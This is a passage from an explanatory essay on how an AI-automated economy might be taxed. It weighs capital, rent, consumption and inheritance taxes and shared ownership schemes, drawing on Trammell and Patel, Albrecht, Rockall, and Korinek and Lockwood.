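maximum revenue as a share of output = labor share / (1 + ε × labor share),

where ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to the fraction of their pay that they keep. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but only 18% when it is 20%. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP. Revenue need not fall in dollars, since output may be much larger by then, but it would be small compared with the income going to capital.

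### The case for taxing capital

Trammell and Patel expect labor's share of income to fall close to zero once machines are plentiful and can do all the work. Their essay, published around New Year 2026, starts from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was below 1, so building more machines reduced capital's share of income. If AI and robots can operate without workers, building more of them will no longer reduce that share.

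Incomes would then become about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The American Gini coefficient is 42 for income, 75 for wealth and more than 90 for shares. Even if everyone saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle around 95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich keep saving more and earning higher returns, the gap keeps widening. Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide.

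Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that easy substitution is not enough to push labor's share to zero. For that to happen, unless people and machines are perfect substitutes, capital has to keep growing faster than labor forever, and people will keep investing only if each new machine earns enough. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and savers want 3%, a new chip has to return 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Labor's share might therefore stop falling at 20% or 30%.

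This is a fair objection to treating zero as inevitable, but the 33% figure overstates how hard endless growth is. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, which also makes continued investment cheaper.

### Who bears a tax on capital?

Albrecht's other objection is that workers may end up paying the tax. Suppose an economy makes one good, capital earns 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1. The government adds a 15% tax to the rental rate and gives all the revenue to workers.

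| | No tax | Tax, amount of capital fixed | Tax, capital adjusts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 54.7 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Wages plus revenue | 60 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| After-tax income of capital | 40 | 34.8 | 31.7 |

If the amount of capital cannot change, its owners pay the whole tax. In the last column, they invest only if they earn the same return after tax as before. The stock of capital shrinks until firms are willing to pay 15% more per machine. With fewer machines, each worker produces less, and workers end up slightly worse off even after receiving all the revenue. The effect on wages grows with capital's share of income. If that share were 60%, the same tax would lower wages by 19% instead of 9%.

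The last column also describes a small country whose capital can move abroad. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make capital more mobile, because automated factories do not have to be near skilled workers. High returns also let capital shift between countries faster. Suppose investors have equal amounts of capital in two countries and put all new investment into the one with the lower tax. That country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if the return is 5% a year, and in less than a year if it is 100%.

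A worldwide tax would leave capital with nowhere to go. But as Albrecht notes, people could still respond by saving less.

Rockall and colleagues find a much larger cost than the table shows. In the version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, a 15% capital tax paid out equally to all households reduces the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and makes the poorest households better off. It also lowers output by 27% and the average wage by 12%. Output would end up about 12% lower than before AI arrived, because the tax discourages the use of older machines as well as AI. The size of this loss depends heavily on how strongly firms in the model respond, so the result is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

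Albrecht's argument applies best to the years when production still requires both workers and machines. If machines could do all the work, a worker's output would no longer depend on the number of machines, and owners could not pass the tax on through lower wages. The tax would slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

### Taxes on rents and consumption

A tax on economic rent avoids this problem, because the owner would keep supplying the input even when taxed. Land is the standard example, since a tax cannot make it shrink or move abroad. But Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources.

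Market power could make AI rents a larger source of tax revenue, but a tax would have to separate those rents from the part of a chip company's margin that repays research. A tax on the extra rent during a chip shortage would leave existing machines in use but give companies less reason to build more.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption. A constant tax on purchases takes the same fraction of people's money whether they spend it now or later, so it does not discourage saving. A 25% tax takes 20 cents of every dollar spent, whether the money came from wages or existing wealth. Raising all of today's American tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%.

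By this reasoning, a tax on AI services that consumers buy does less harm than a tax on chips, which raises firms' costs and discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood would turn to capital taxes mainly if evasion or other practical problems limited how much a consumption tax could raise.

A consumption tax collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything. Trammell and Patel accept that, in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax would cause no inefficiency if the revenue were paid out equally. But ownership would still become more concentrated, and they also want to limit the power that comes with ownership. They especially favor taxing large inheritances, because about half of what people leave is money they had expected to spend themselves, so taxing it should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

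### Shared ownership

Another approach is to give people capital before its returns rise. A government could hold shares in a public fund and pay out the income, or give each person shares directly, which economists call "universal basic capital." Korinek and Lockwood regard this as insurance. The payments rise automatically if AI greatly increases returns to capital. If AI has less effect than expected, the shares earn little, but people have also lost less of their wage income.

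The household at the start of this section needed $700,000 of capital to break even, because only the increase in the return on that capital offset its lower wage. A household that is given shares gains the whole return, so at 5% a year, about $90,000 of shares would make up for a 7% real loss on wages of $65,000.

If investors already expect large AI profits, share prices reflect them, and a fund that buys at those prices earns only an ordinary return. The redistribution then comes from the tax that paid for the shares. The fund earns more only if profits exceed expectations. In the June conversation, Trammell argued for raising the money with a broad tax and buying shares on the market, instead of seizing the shares of whichever company is best known. Investors would then have less reason to fear losing their shares if a company succeeded.

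Imas noted that shares would not generate enough income to help someone who loses a job within months. A negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, could start as soon as it became law. Choosing which shares to buy is also hard, since today's leading AI company could fail and a robotics firm could take its place. But a later government can cancel a payment more easily than it can take away property, and people who could no longer earn a living from work would have little besides the payment to rely on.
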